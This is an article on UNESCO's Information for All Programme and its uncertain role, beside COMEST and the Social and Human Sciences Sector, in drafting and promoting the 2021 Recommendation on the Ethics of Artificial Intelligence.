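# UNESCO's Information for All Programme and the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

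## IFAP, COMEST and UNESCO's two sectors before the Recommendation (1998–2018)

The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) is a specialised UN agency. In November 2021 its Member States adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a text of principles and policy advice that states apply voluntarily. Since 2001 UNESCO has also run the Information for All Programme (IFAP), an intergovernmental programme on access to information and knowledge whose priorities include information ethics.

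The Recommendation came from UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector, not from IFAP, and built on a study by COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology. It is harder to establish whether IFAP has since promoted the Recommendation, by making it known and discussed, or implemented it, by getting laws, institutions or practice changed to match. This is partly because both that sector and the one responsible for IFAP had worked on the ethics of digital technology for two decades before attention turned to AI.

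### Who decides what in UNESCO

Formally, UNESCO's Member States make decisions and its staff carry them out. Pohle (2016) describes this structure in *Information for All*, a doctoral thesis on UNESCO's information policy. The General Conference, where each Member State has one vote, sets the general direction and adopts international instruments such as recommendations. States usually settle these by consensus, so most of the bargaining happens during drafting. An Executive Board of 58 states meets every six months and turns the Conference's decisions into programmes and budgets. The Secretariat, with about 2,000 people under a Director-General, does the daily work. Its programme staff are divided into sectors, including the two relevant here, the Social and Human Sciences Sector and the Communication and Information Sector, which works on media, access to information and digital policy.

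In practice, staff have more freedom than this suggests. Pohle describes a Secretariat where much depends on individuals and on rivalries between units, and where officials rely on outside experts from their own professions. Sectors used to direct grants to the non-governmental organisations most useful to them, and so ended up funding their own expert circles. These habits could plausibly have led to two sectors with two sets of ethics experts.

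UNESCO's sectors work alongside intergovernmental programmes, which have councils of states, and advisory commissions, whose individual members are chosen for their expertise. UNESCO's founders debated the same choice between states and experts in the 1940s. French delegates wanted a non-governmental organisation with a strong role for experts, but the United States and the United Kingdom argued that such a body would never carry political weight. UNESCO became an intergovernmental organisation, with experts in a consulting role.

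### IFAP, a programme run by governments

IFAP's main organ is its Intergovernmental Council. In September 2020 the Council had 22 Member States and was about to hold only its eleventh meeting in nineteen years, according to IFACCA's *UNESCO IFAP set to deliberate on challenges in building inclusive knowledge societies* (2020), a UNESCO notice republished by a federation of arts councils. A Bureau of six Member States meets twice a year. It approves projects that draw on IFAP's special funds, makes recommendations to the Council and sees that the Council's resolutions take effect, according to *33rd Bureau Meeting of the Intergovernmental Council*, a notice from IFLA, the international library federation.

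The Communication and Information Sector supplies IFAP's secretariat, and the programme's Secretary is a UNESCO director. Member States can also set up national IFAP committees to apply the programme's aims in national policy and local projects. Digital Watch's 2026 report *UNESCO IFAP focuses on digital inclusion* mentions a new manual to guide the "revitalisation" of these committees, which implies that many had become inactive.

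The programme's basic job is to help governments write national information policies, as UNAOC's *Information for All Programme (IFAP) Information Society Observatory* (2009) puts it in a directory entry. Its six priorities appear in the International Publishers Association's *IPA Vice President at 13th UNESCO IFAP Council*:

- information for development
- information literacy
- information preservation
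- information ethics
- information accessibility
- multilingualism in cyberspace

*In Search of a Code of Global Information Ethics* (Capurro and Britz, 2010) lists only three IFAP priorities, and the ethical, legal and social side of information technology is already one of them.

IFAP also has its own experts, in six working groups. The Ethics Working Group covers the ethical, legal and societal aspects of information and communication technologies, according to its UNESCO web page, *Information Ethics Working Group (IEWG)*. On paper, this remit is wide enough to include AI without amendment. The page lists fifteen members, nearly all of them academics, from countries including Belgium, China, India, Jamaica, Morocco and South Africa.

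IFAP has no power to make a UNESCO standard. Its Council can pass resolutions about the programme, its Bureau can approve projects, and both can make recommendations. If the Council's states agree on an ethical text, it still has to go to the General Conference, where every other Member State has a say.

### COMEST, a commission of individuals

COMEST is three years older than IFAP; the Executive Board adopted its statutes on 7 May 1998. Under UNESCO's *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), the Director-General appoints 18 members, who serve in a personal capacity for four years, renewable once. The commission's main task is to advise UNESCO on its programme in the ethics of science and technology. It is also meant to be a forum for ideas, spot early signs of risk, advise decision-makers, and encourage dialogue among scientists, decision-makers and the public. Member States may attend only as observers.

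COMEST has no power of decision and does not even set its own agenda, which the Director-General draws up after consulting the commission's president. After each session, however, it sends a report and recommendations to the Director-General, who passes the results to the governing bodies. Sydnes, in *Ethical Advice across Scientific and Geographic Borders*, likewise describes the commission's reports as going to the General Conference.

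COMEST's statutes invite the heads of eleven other bodies to take part in its work, including the presidents of UNESCO's five intergovernmental science programmes, the two bioethics committees, and the Pugwash Conference, an association of scientists concerned with arms control. IFAP did not exist in 1998 and so could not be on the list. Nearly two decades later, UNESCO (2017), in an evaluation of its bioethics and science-ethics work, still counted eleven such ex officio members and described them as representing science programmes and science communities. Apparently nobody ever added a seat for IFAP, which would have been the easiest way to create a standing link between the two bodies.

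### Two early claims to digital ethics

UNESCO's two sectors took up information ethics at almost the same time. UNESCO held INFOethics conferences in 1997, 1998 and 2000. *UNESCO and INFOethics* (Pohle, 2014) recounts that experts there were already discussing privacy in cyberspace and how companies and governments exploited users' data, years before Facebook existed. The conferences had little influence beyond information specialists, but they put information ethics on UNESCO's agenda. Pohle's thesis treats them and the creation of IFAP as two of the three processes that shaped UNESCO's policy on the information society.

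COMEST took up the information society at its first session, in Oslo in April 1999, alongside energy and fresh water. Briggle's encyclopedia article, *World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology*, lists the information society among the subjects of COMEST's first four subcommissions. The information society subcommission met on 18 and 19 June 2001, and the library record of COMEST's report has access to information, social exclusion and democracy among its subject headings. These are close to IFAP's own topics, so the overlap between the two dates from 2001, the year IFAP was created.

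### Action Line C10

UNESCO's next mandate came from the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Geneva plan was divided into "action lines", each assigned to a UN body, and it made UNESCO responsible for Action Line C10, on the ethical dimensions of the information society. Capurro and Britz summarise C10 as calling on everyone involved to raise awareness of the ethical side of information technology, promote the common good and prevent abusive uses, and on academics to keep researching the subject.

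The C10 mandate went to UNESCO as a whole and did not specify which sector would do the work. Early activity under C10 consisted mostly of regional meetings on information ethics, held in Santo Domingo in December 2006, Tshwane in February 2007, Strasbourg in September 2007 and Hanoi in March 2008. A workshop on the ethics of e-government followed in Magaliesburg, South Africa, in February 2009. Coetzee Bester, who sat on the workshop's academic steering committee, later joined IFAP's Ethics Working Group, so there is some continuity of people between this work and IFAP.

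C10 had changed by 2023. UNESCO's *WSIS Action Lines C10*, the programme entry for the session at that year's summit forum, lists the Social and Human Sciences Sector as the organiser and the Recommendation as the subject. It describes the sector's new tools for applying the Recommendation and does not mention IFAP. The following year's session listed only "UNESCO" as the organiser, but the moderator, Mariagrazia Squicciarini, was acting director in the same sector. UNESCO's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2024), the background text to that session, traces the Recommendation back to decades of work on the ethics of science and credits COMEST and the International Bioethics Committee by name. Neither the text nor the speakers' listed roles mention IFAP.

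Two sessions are too few to show when the change happened or to rule out shared work in the years between. But they make it hard to argue that C10 gives IFAP a special claim to AI ethics today, because the sector in charge of the Recommendation was convening the sessions and using them to present it.

### The code of ethics for the information society

IFAP made its own attempt at a general ethical text around 2011, when its Council proposed a code of ethics for the information society after long preparation. Capurro and Britz report that UNESCO wanted a global code based on regional discussions, and one stated aim of the Hanoi conference was to contribute to the draft.

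An early version of the *Proposed Code of Ethics for the Information Society* has an incomplete date ("2007") and includes comments from an African meeting in square brackets. It has eleven articles and five aims: to reaffirm the ethical dimensions of the information society, foster human rights, extend the public domain of information, enable diverse content, and promote access. Some provisions are fairly concrete. Under them, governments should open public records, with exceptions for privacy and national security, and encourage cheap internet access for schools and libraries. Organisations that hold personal data should follow international standards of fair practice, and standard-setters should favour open technical standards.

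The draft code provided for very little enforcement. Anyone could accept it, including companies and associations as well as governments, either informally, "as a moral obligation", or by signing. Signatories could add their own commitments and withdraw at any time. An "observatory" to monitor compliance "could be established". The African commenters found the privacy article too general and wanted it to state more clearly what individuals, organisations and governments each had to do. The Council's text came some four years after this draft, so its details may well have differed.

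Capurro led the academic team behind the Magaliesburg workshop, but he and Britz warned that a code could distract from ethical thinking. They argued that the regional declarations look alike because they use the same human-rights vocabulary, but that the words mean different things in different places. Privacy matters a great deal in Western countries, for instance, and Buddhist traditions understand it differently. A code that hides these differences will seem more settled than it is. They also drew on the philosopher John Ladd, who argued that professional codes can make people complacent and even give cover to irresponsible conduct. Capurro and Britz still accepted that a common declaration was possible and necessary, provided that a long critical discussion came first.

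It is less clear how governments received the Council's code than how they received a related resolution two years later. UNESCO's *Ethics and privacy in cyberspace* (2013) went before the Executive Board that year, and in November the General Conference debated a resolution on internet issues, including the ethics of the information society. Many Member States worried about the effects on national security, innovation and economic growth, and the resolution passed only after a long debate and substantial rewriting. The debate shows the general political climate but is not evidence of how governments received the code. In the 2014 article, Pohle judged that UNESCO's search for a global consensus on ethical values in the digital age had not reached a conclusion, so the code cannot have produced that consensus.

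The field's difficult history may have made it hard to win support for any such text. Pohle calls communication and information the most contested of UNESCO's areas of work. In the 1970s and 1980s, developing countries used UNESCO to press for a new world order in information and the media. The dispute ended with the United States leaving in 1984, followed by the United Kingdom and Singapore, and UNESCO lost about a third of its budget. Even the modest recommendation on multilingualism and access to cyberspace, adopted in 2003, took six years to pass. The Social and Human Sciences Sector's ethics programme had an easier history, producing international declarations on the human genome (1997), genetic data (2003) and bioethics (2005).

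### COMEST's report on robots

UNESCO's programme on the ethics of science and technology, COMEST's field, lost funding despite its good record. Several states suspended their contributions in 2011, after UNESCO admitted Palestine, and UNESCO then cut its spending by about 35%. According to UNESCO's evaluators, activity spending in COMEST's field fell from $881,262 in 2010–2011 to $125,100 in 2012–2013. When the Executive Board ranked programmes in 2013, bioethics got an A and the ethics of science and technology got a C. UNESCO merged the two programmes into one section, and only one member of the old science-ethics staff moved to it. By June 2017, six people at headquarters ran the section. The evaluators found strong support for integrating COMEST more closely with the International Bioethics Committee, possibly through a full merger.

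COMEST wrote its report on robotics ethics in these straitened years. It formed a working group in September 2015, which met in Paris in May 2016 to agree on an outline. The full commission discussed a preliminary version later that year, and the final text is dated 14 September 2017 (COMEST, 2017). According to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*, the push came from Pugwash, whose president has one of the commission's ex officio seats. That helps explain the COMEST report's attention to armed robots and the changing nature of warfare.

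COMEST's report on robotics covered weapons as well as robots in transport, health care, education, agriculture and the home. Gènéthique's *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics*, a news item, gives the aim as proposing an ethical framework and encouraging public scrutiny. COMEST was concerned about machines that blur the line between human and machine, and how this affects ideas such as agency and responsibility.

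This starting point differs from that of the information code. The 2007 draft deals with who can get information, who controls it and who abuses it, and has no provision on machines that make decisions. AI raises both sets of questions, and IFAP could reasonably have claimed those about access and personal data. But COMEST had noted in 2017 that robotics increasingly relies on AI, and when it turned to AI itself in 2019, it could build on its robotics report and its work on the Internet of Things, according to the abstract of COMEST's *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

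## How the Recommendation was written, and what IFAP contributed (2019–2021)

COMEST finished its study of AI in February 2019, and UNESCO adopted the Recommendation 33 months later. Staff of the Social and Human Sciences Sector supported the drafters and negotiators. IFAP has no formal role in UNESCO's official accounts of the process, but its Ethics Working Group says that it contributed.

### COMEST's study and the mandate

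An extended working group of COMEST wrote the study. It dealt mainly with AI's effects on UNESCO's own fields of education, science, culture, and communication and information, but also covered peace, sustainability, gender equality and the specific challenges facing Africa. COMEST also identified twelve general principles for an eventual recommendation, including human rights, autonomy, explainability and accountability, according to UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working document for the people who would write the first draft.

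COMEST had therefore covered communication and information, IFAP's field, before anyone started drafting. The drafters could write about it without having to ask IFAP.

The General Conference based its discussion in November 2019 on the study. In 40 C/Resolution 37 it gave the Director-General two years to produce a draft recommendation. States do not ratify a recommendation, but the General Conference invites them to report on what they have done about it, generally every four years.

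### The experts' draft and the consultation

In March 2020 the Director-General appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group, whose 24 independent members came from all of UNESCO's regions. They had to work online because of the pandemic, and finished UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) by 15 May, after about six weeks.

UNESCO then consulted the public from June to August. It received more than 800 responses online and held regional meetings with over 500 participants, and its partners ran workshops for about 500 more people. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the revised version that the experts completed on 7 September, reports over 50,000 comments in total. According to its cover note, the head of the Social and Human Sciences Sector and the sector's bioethics and science-ethics section supported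 the experts.

The Member States had until the end of 2020 to comment on the draft. Forty-eight of them did, along with two observers, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). UNESCO's Secretariat worked these comments into the text in January and February 2021. The resulting *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021) went to a special committee of technical and legal experts nominated by the Member States.

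### The negotiation of 2021

The committee met online in April and again in June, with about 300 participants from 102 Member States and 49 observers. It got through only a small part of the text in its first week. The chairperson, from Kuwait, then arranged three weeks of informal talks, where states spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments.

In one of the larger arguments, some states feared that ethical principles might displace human rights law and insisted that human rights law rank above them. Global Partners Digital (2021), an outside group that had responded to the public consultation, listed the stronger treatment of human rights among the improvements in the final text. Russia secured the words "on a voluntary basis" in the clause that recommends the text to states.

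The committee also agreed to stop calling access to information a right, because some states wanted to recognise only the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the preamble, "rights to information" became "access to information" in a phrase about barriers, while privacy was still called a right. This was a loss for IFAP, whose central subject is access to information, but a modest one because the Recommendation is not binding.

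The committee finalized UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 June. The Director-General submitted it to the General Conference as the *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and the Conference adopted it on 23 November.

### The Ethics Working Group's claim

The claim that IFAP took part rests on one sentence. UNESCO's web page *Information Ethics Working Group* states that the group "has brought its expertise to this global standard setting document". The group made this claim at the time, when the Recommendation was in its final stage of approval. But the page does not explain what the expertise was, who offered it, or which part of the text it affected.

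No written submission from the group has come to light, though one would settle the matter. Its absence is only weak evidence that the group did not contribute, because any of the 800 online responses could have come from the group or one of its members. Other contributors did leave a record. A committee of UN agencies discussed the first version on 29 July 2020 and sent the experts written comments, published as the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on the Ethics* (2020). The Social and Human Sciences Sector was closely involved even in this contribution. UNESCO led the group that prepared it, and the sector's head moderated the discussion of it, according to a report by the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2020).

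IFAP's Council had a good opportunity to take a position when it met online from 22 to 25 September 2020, two weeks after the experts had finished their revised draft and three months before the deadline for states' comments. The advance notice that IFACCA republished describes a meeting about IFAP's next strategic plan and the pandemic, and does not mention the Recommendation. But the notice was short and may not have covered the full agenda, so the Council may still have discussed the draft. Its members were also free to comment as individual governments, in which case their views would not appear under IFAP's name.

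The working group's page does not identify a drafter either. It gives its members' posts and publications in some detail but does not describe any of them as having sat on the Ad Hoc Expert Group. It also lists talks. The group's chair, the Belgian law professor Yves Poullet, compared international texts on AI ethics at a meeting in March 2021. His talk at a Nairobi workshop that August, *Beyond AI Ethics UNESCO Recommendations* (Poullet, 2021), presented the case for regulating AI by law as well as ethics. By then the negotiators had settled the text. The group did not hold its first conference on the Recommendation until April 2022. *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Green, 2022), a set of slides by a vice-chair of IFAP, calls that event the group's "inaugural conference".

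Comparing the drafts gives some indirect evidence in the group's favour. In May 2020 the experts' short passage on communication and information dealt with machine translation, journalism and disinformation. By September they had added access to information, privacy, and media and information literacy. They had also added literacy to the preamble, along with references to the UN's review of the World Summit on the Information Society and to UNESCO's 2015 recommendation on documentary heritage. These are IFAP's subjects, and they entered the text during the public consultation.

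The adopted Recommendation also has a separate chapter on communication and information, which the September draft lacked. That draft had ten policy areas and put its paragraphs on hate speech and support for the media at the end of the chapter on health. The text that reached the negotiators in April 2021 had eleven areas, so the new chapter was almost certainly added over the winter, when the Secretariat was incorporating the states' comments.

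So somebody argued successfully for IFAP's subjects, perhaps twice. It could have been the Ethics Working Group, or equally a government, a library association, a press-freedom organisation, or colleagues in the Communication and Information Sector. The group's claim is plausible if it means that members sent comments or talked to the drafters, but no evidence found so far connects them to a particular sentence in the Recommendation.

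### What IFAP's sector contributed

The Communication and Information Sector's influence is much easier to trace, mainly through the ROAM principles: human rights, openness, accessibility and multi-stakeholder participation. UNESCO's Member States endorsed these principles in 2015 as a framework for the internet. The Internet Universality Indicators provide a way to assess individual countries against them, and *Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies*, a 2019 UNESCO study, applied them to AI.

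The working document of April 2020 recommended the ROAM framework to the experts as a strong foundation for their principles. Its table of possible policy actions drew heavily on the 2019 study. One of these actions was to create open repositories for publicly funded or publicly owned data. Paragraph 75 of the adopted text includes this in almost the same words, with source code added. The experts cited the ROAM principles and the indicators in their first version. During the negotiation, Iran tried to remove the reference to the indicators, arguing that there was no consensus on them, but other states opposed this and the reference stayed.

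IFAP is much harder to find in UNESCO's working document. The introduction covers the summit mandate behind Action Line C10 and then the ethics bodies (COMEST and two bioethics committees). The list of abbreviations includes COMEST and ROAM but not IFAP. The fifth annex lists thirteen UNESCO sources for the experts to consider, including both COMEST reports and the ROAM study, but nothing by IFAP.

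The sixth annex does mention the programme, in one line of a list of UN activities related to AI. The line records that IFAP "examined and approved" its code of ethics for the information society. The Secretariat therefore knew about the code but treated it as background and left it off the experts' reading list.

IFAP should not be credited with the ROAM principles just because the same sector runs its secretariat. According to the preamble of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (published 2022), the General Conference endorsed the principles and the International Programme for the Development of Communication endorsed the indicators. That programme, which is in the same sector as IFAP, is mentioned because it had backed a document that the drafters wanted to cite. IFAP could have been mentioned in the same way for its code, but no one thought the code worth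 citing.

### Paragraphs 137 to 139

The adopted Recommendation does not mention IFAP by name, even in the three-paragraph chapter on promotion, where one would expect it.

In paragraph 137, the principal UN agency for promoting and disseminating the text is UNESCO as a whole. Paragraph 138 commits UNESCO to working with other organisations, "including its bodies, such as" COMEST, the International Bioethics Committee and the Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee.

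IFAP was already absent from the equivalent paragraphs of the experts' draft in September 2020, which named 11 UN bodies and 24 other organisations, including the Caribbean Public Services Association. States later cut these lists because no list could be complete. They made an exception for the three ethics bodies after asking the head of the Social and Human Sciences Sector for clarification. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, they did so because these bodies had a "specific and relevant ethical mandate".

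By that test IFAP is a borderline case. Ethics is the whole purpose of the other three, while information ethics is one of IFAP's six priorities. It probably also mattered that the official the states consulted ran the sector that supports COMEST. Still, the words "such as" leave the list open, and the paragraph is about cooperation with outside organisations. It does not give COMEST sole charge of promoting the Recommendation or prevent IFAP from promoting it.

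Paragraph 139 looks more promising for IFAP. Within UNESCO, it gives the mandate "to promote and protect" to governments and intergovernmental bodies. Read literally, that fits IFAP better than COMEST, the commission that started the process, because of the two only IFAP is an intergovernmental body in the ordinary sense.

But IFAP can cite paragraph 139 only as permission, not as an assignment. The relevant words come in a clause beginning "Even though", in a sentence whose main point is that civil society also matters. The clause refers to an existing mandate and does not create one. It does not specify which intergovernmental bodies it means, though the General Conference and the Executive Board are the obvious candidates. Nor does it specify what they are to promote and protect, though the chapter's title suggests the Recommendation itself. The sentence is unchanged from the September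 2020 draft, so the negotiators apparently saw no division of labour in it that was worth arguing about.

Two other provisions of the Recommendation give IFAP a better basis for involvement. Under paragraph 78, Member States should bring AI ethics into the discussions of relevant intergovernmental forums, and IFAP's Council is one. Under the opening clauses, states should also bring the Recommendation to the attention of public authorities, researchers and civil society, which a national IFAP committee could do. Both provisions are addressed to governments, so IFAP would be acting because its members wanted it to.

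### IFAP's six priorities in the adopted text

IFAP's case for involvement is much stronger on subject matter. Each of its six priorities has a counterpart in the Recommendation.

| IFAP priority | Closest paragraphs | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information for development | 80 | Support international cooperation on AI for development, especially for poorer countries |
| Information literacy | 114 | Invest in digital, media and information literacy, including an understanding of recommender systems |
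| Information preservation | 94, 100 | Use AI to preserve documentary and other heritage, and help libraries and archives open up their collections |
| Information ethics | 72–74, 106 | Protect personal data; develop AI ethics teaching at all levels |
| Information accessibility | 112, 113 | Use AI to improve access to information, and protect that access when software selects or removes content |
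| Multilingualism in cyberspace | 95, 106 | Examine what translation tools and voice assistants do to languages; offer AI ethics courses in local and indigenous languages |

The match is closest on accessibility. Paragraph 112 suggests using AI to help researchers, journalists and the general public find information, and to get governments to publish more of it without being asked. IFAP could have adopted that text unchanged as a work programme. Paragraph 113 addresses the risk that automated moderation may cut people off from information. It calls for users to have access to diverse viewpoints, to be told when a platform removes their content, and to have a way to appeal.

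The Recommendation also says that AI may help preserve endangered languages (paragraph 94), but that automated translation and voice assistants could speed their disappearance if people use those languages less (paragraph 95). States argued over the languages for AI ethics courses as well. They settled on "local languages, including indigenous languages" and left out "minority languages", which most thought the phrase already covered. Russia asked the rapporteur to record its concern that linguistic minorities would be disadvantaged.

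Information for development is the IFAP priority that matches the Recommendation least closely. Paragraph 80 covers money, expertise, data and infrastructure for AI in poorer countries, and IFAP's usual work of helping governments write information policies is a small part of that.

This overlap does not prove that IFAP influenced the text. COMEST had put communication and information among its main concerns in 2019, and the ROAM study covered open data and digital divides, so the drafters had ample material on these subjects from other sources. *UNESCO's humanistic approach to information ethics*, a set of slides by Hu, a UNESCO programme specialist, presents the Recommendation under IFAP's information ethics priority. That is a reasonable way to organise IFAP's later work, but it is not an account of where the text came from.

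Much of the Recommendation also falls outside IFAP's usual subjects. Only four of its eleven policy areas are close to them: data policy, culture, education and research, and communication and information. The others cover topics such as the energy use and carbon footprint of AI, women's careers in technology, retraining for workers, monopolies, and the safety of medical systems. Under the Recommendation, states should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, or give AI systems legal personality. Paragraph 125 calls for guidelines on companion robots and robots that care for older people, which is much closer to COMEST's 2017 report than to anything in IFAP's code.

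How far outside depends on how broadly one reads "information ethics". The Ethics Working Group reads it very broadly. Its page lists health care robots, automated cars, facial recognition and genetic manipulation among its subjects. As a group of academics, it can discuss any subject, but IFAP's Council would find it harder to justify a project on labour markets or monopolies, where the programme has no priority of its own and no obvious experience.

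## Workshops by IFAP, assessment tools by the ethics staff (2022–2024)

Work on the Recommendation split in two soon after states adopted it. The Social and Human Sciences Sector developed methods for governments, found donors to pay for them and took them to individual countries. IFAP's Ethics Working Group held meetings and helped put lectures online. The clearest example of the two working together is an October 2023 workshop on generative AI.

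### The ethics staff recruit governments

On 3 February 2022 about 70 Member States formed a Group of Friends, an informal network that meets to share experience of applying the Recommendation. UNESCO's *Contribution to the 2022 report to the Commission of Science and Technology* (2023) also reports that Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Morocco were starting to set up national bodies, such as steering committees on AI ethics. These bodies were to oversee trials of assessment tools that UNESCO had not yet finished.

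Besides the Ethics Working Group, UNESCO had a separate group of outside advisers, the High-Level Expert Group on implementation. Dietmar Harhoff had belonged to it since December 2021, weeks after the Recommendation's adoption, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Bucharest Conference on "Building a Global Ethical Framework for AI"* (2022).

The Recommendation called for UNESCO to develop two tools, the Readiness Assessment and the Ethical Impact Assessment. Secretariat staff created them with an advisory group of experts from different disciplines and cultures. The staff showed prototypes at a forum in Namibia in September 2022 and launched both tools that December, at the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI.

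### How the Readiness Assessment works

The Readiness Assessment examines a whole country along five dimensions, each with its own set of indicators. The scientific and educational indicators, for example, include spending on research and development, research output and AI talent. AI experts, data scientists and others also explain their priorities and concerns in a national consultation. The findings go into a country report, and UNESCO works with the government on detailed policy recommendations to fill the gaps.

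UNESCO (2025) gives an example of what the assessments found under each dimension:

| Dimension | Country | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Chile | Ministries did not coordinate clearly on data |
| Social and cultural | Senegal | Farming and environmental models trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas worked badly elsewhere |
| Scientific and educational | South Africa | 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a world average of about 44% |
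| Economic | Indonesia | Research and development received 0.2% of GDP |
| Technical and infrastructural | Kenya | 17% of people in rural areas had internet connections, against 44% in cities |

According to Chile's assessment, agencies could not share data quickly and securely because ministries did not coordinate on its quality and management. UNESCO blames this problem for three other gaps: Chile had no policies on AI and the environment, knew too little about governing technology in the public sector, and lacked information on how technologies affected children, women and sexual minorities. The link to data sharing is easier to see for the last gap than for the first, since a government can write an environmental policy without perfect data.

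UNESCO's *Contribution to the 20-year report to the Commission of Science and Technology* (2025) states that Chile later used the recommendations to inform national legislation. It adds that early results contributed to AI policies or strategies in Gabon, Morocco, Mozambique and Senegal, and laid the foundation for UNESCO's help with the African Union's continental AI strategy. This is full implementation, or close to it. But UNESCO is describing the success of its own programme, and does not specify which legal provisions came from an assessment and which a government would have adopted anyway.

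The programme grew quickly. In 2024 UNESCO counted over 50 countries applying the Recommendation through its tools. The 20-year report, written for a meeting in April 2025, gives a figure of almost 60 countries working with UNESCO on the two assessments. Later in 2025 UNESCO counted over 70 countries for the Readiness Assessment alone. These figures include countries where the work was unfinished, so the number of finished reports must be lower.

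Much of this growth depended on donors. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, paid for assessments in 15 countries through three projects, and Japan paid for assessments in 24 through two. A European Commission project covers another 18, which brings the total to 57 if no country appears twice. The Commission's money probably comes from a June 2023 agreement, which GCED Clearinghouse (2023) reported as worth €4 million and meant to help the least developed countries establish national legislation. If so, the budget is roughly €220,000 per country, although some of the money went to a network of experts.

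### The Ethical Impact Assessment and states' reports

The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a single AI system rather than a country and corresponds to the first of the Recommendation's eleven policy areas. A government might learn from its Readiness Assessment that hospitals and ministries share data badly. It could then use the Ethical Impact Assessment to examine a diagnostic system that one of those hospitals wants to buy.

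UNESCO planned to test both tools in 2023, and the European Commission's project includes trials of both. But the national results that UNESCO described in 2025 came from the Readiness Assessment, which suggests that the Ethical Impact Assessment was further behind, or at least had produced less for UNESCO to publicise.

Periodic reports, in which governments give their own account of the measures they have taken, are a third way to follow what states do. On the usual four-year cycle, the first round for the Recommendation would come around 2025. A Readiness Assessment may provide useful material for these reports, but it also includes the views of UNESCO and the people consulted, who may be more critical.

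### IFAP's place in the assessments

UNESCO's accounts credit the two tools to the Secretariat and its advisers, and the country work to governments and donors. They do not give IFAP a role in any of this. The ethics section of the 20-year report lists milestones starting with the creation of COMEST in 1998, including the assessment tools, a platform for women in AI ethics and a business council co-chaired by Microsoft and Telefónica, but does not mention IFAP.

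Summary reports like these leave out small contributions. A member of the Ethics Working Group could have advised on a tool, and a national IFAP committee would be an obvious participant in its country's consultation. If either happened, UNESCO did not think it important enough to report.

The findings on Senegal's languages and Kenya's rural connections concern multilingualism and access to information, both of which are IFAP subjects. As with the drafting, the ethics staff did not need IFAP to deal with these subjects.

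The Communication and Information Sector was also assessing countries, using its Internet Universality Indicators. By the end of 2022 this assessment was under way in 44 countries, though only six had completed it. Kenya and Senegal had both carried it out, so UNESCO has assessed each of them once for the internet and once for AI.

In slides on information ethics, Hu presents IFAP's priorities together with the 44 internet assessments, an online course for judges on AI, and a list of digital skills for civil servants. At least some of this work came from outside IFAP. UNESCO credits the International Programme for the Development of Communication, not IFAP, with supporting an African meeting on the internet assessments in March 2022. The course is part of a UNESCO initiative on AI and the rule of law. A working group of the Broadband Commission, a UN body on internet access, produced the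 skills list in collaboration with Nokia.

### The Ethics Working Group's meetings and lectures

UNESCO credits IFAP with promoting the Recommendation. In its report on 2022, UNESCO mentions that IFAP's Ethics Working Group convened a global discussion in April on how to support implementation, followed by regional conferences.

The working group lists the 20 April event under Brussels, while JNC-UNESCO's *Brainstorming on the implementation of UNESCO’s AI Ethics recommendation* (2022), a notice from Jamaica's national commission for UNESCO, describes an online session with 125 experts and stakeholders. Presumably the organisers were in Brussels and most of the audience joined online. Cordel Green of Jamaica spoke on protecting individual liberties, and Hu on applying the ROAM principles to AI. Stefaan Verhulst, a member of the working group, discussed how to apply the Recommendation locally.

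IFAP was able to assemble a fair-sized international audience of 125 experts within five months of the Recommendation's adoption. Even a much larger attendance would be evidence only of promotion, not of any effect on the participants. Many of them probably knew the text already, and a head count does not distinguish officials who can change a policy from professors who teach the subject.

The regional workshop for South and South-East Asia followed on 29 September 2022. The University of Hyderabad, the Ethics Working Group and an academic network, the Global AI Ethics Network for Social Good, organised the three-hour online meeting. UNESCO's *Problem of Inclusivity and Cultural Diversity* (2022), the workshop's concept note, raises the question of how the Recommendation should apply in a region where social and cultural divisions can determine who benefits from a technology and who is excluded.

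This was a useful question to ask about a text written for the whole world, and it resembles Capurro and Britz's earlier worry about global codes. The talks covered AI bias in South-East Asia, responsible AI in Malaysia, and the need for different disciplines in Thailand to discuss AI's social effects together. Most of the speakers listed in UNESCO's programme were academics, and a few came from think tanks, broadcasting and business. None is listed as staff of the Social and Human Sciences Sector. IFAP's governing body took part through Jandhyala Prabhakar Rao, India's member of the IFAP Bureau, who convened the academic network and gave the concluding remarks.

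UNESCO's regional office and India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology held a meeting in India in June 2024 on how to build ethical safeguards into national and state AI strategies. *UNESCO and MeitY organise national stakeholder workshop on ethics of AI* reports that senior officials from central ministries attended, along with state governments, the government's policy institute NITI Aayog and the technology industry association NASSCOM. These participants were in a position to rewrite a strategy, though the speakers at the earlier Hyderabad meeting may have had more to say about caste, language or religion.

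The working group's webinar series, *Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, is part of *AI Ethics: Global Perspectives*, a collection of free lectures. UNESCO names the partners as the working group, the Global AI Ethics Consortium and the GovLab, a research centre at New York University. Verhulst co-founded the GovLab, and Christoph Lütge, another member of the working group, supplied the group's news from the consortium. As in Hyderabad, members relied on their own universities and networks. This must have kept costs low, and it helps explain why so much of the work took the form of lectures.

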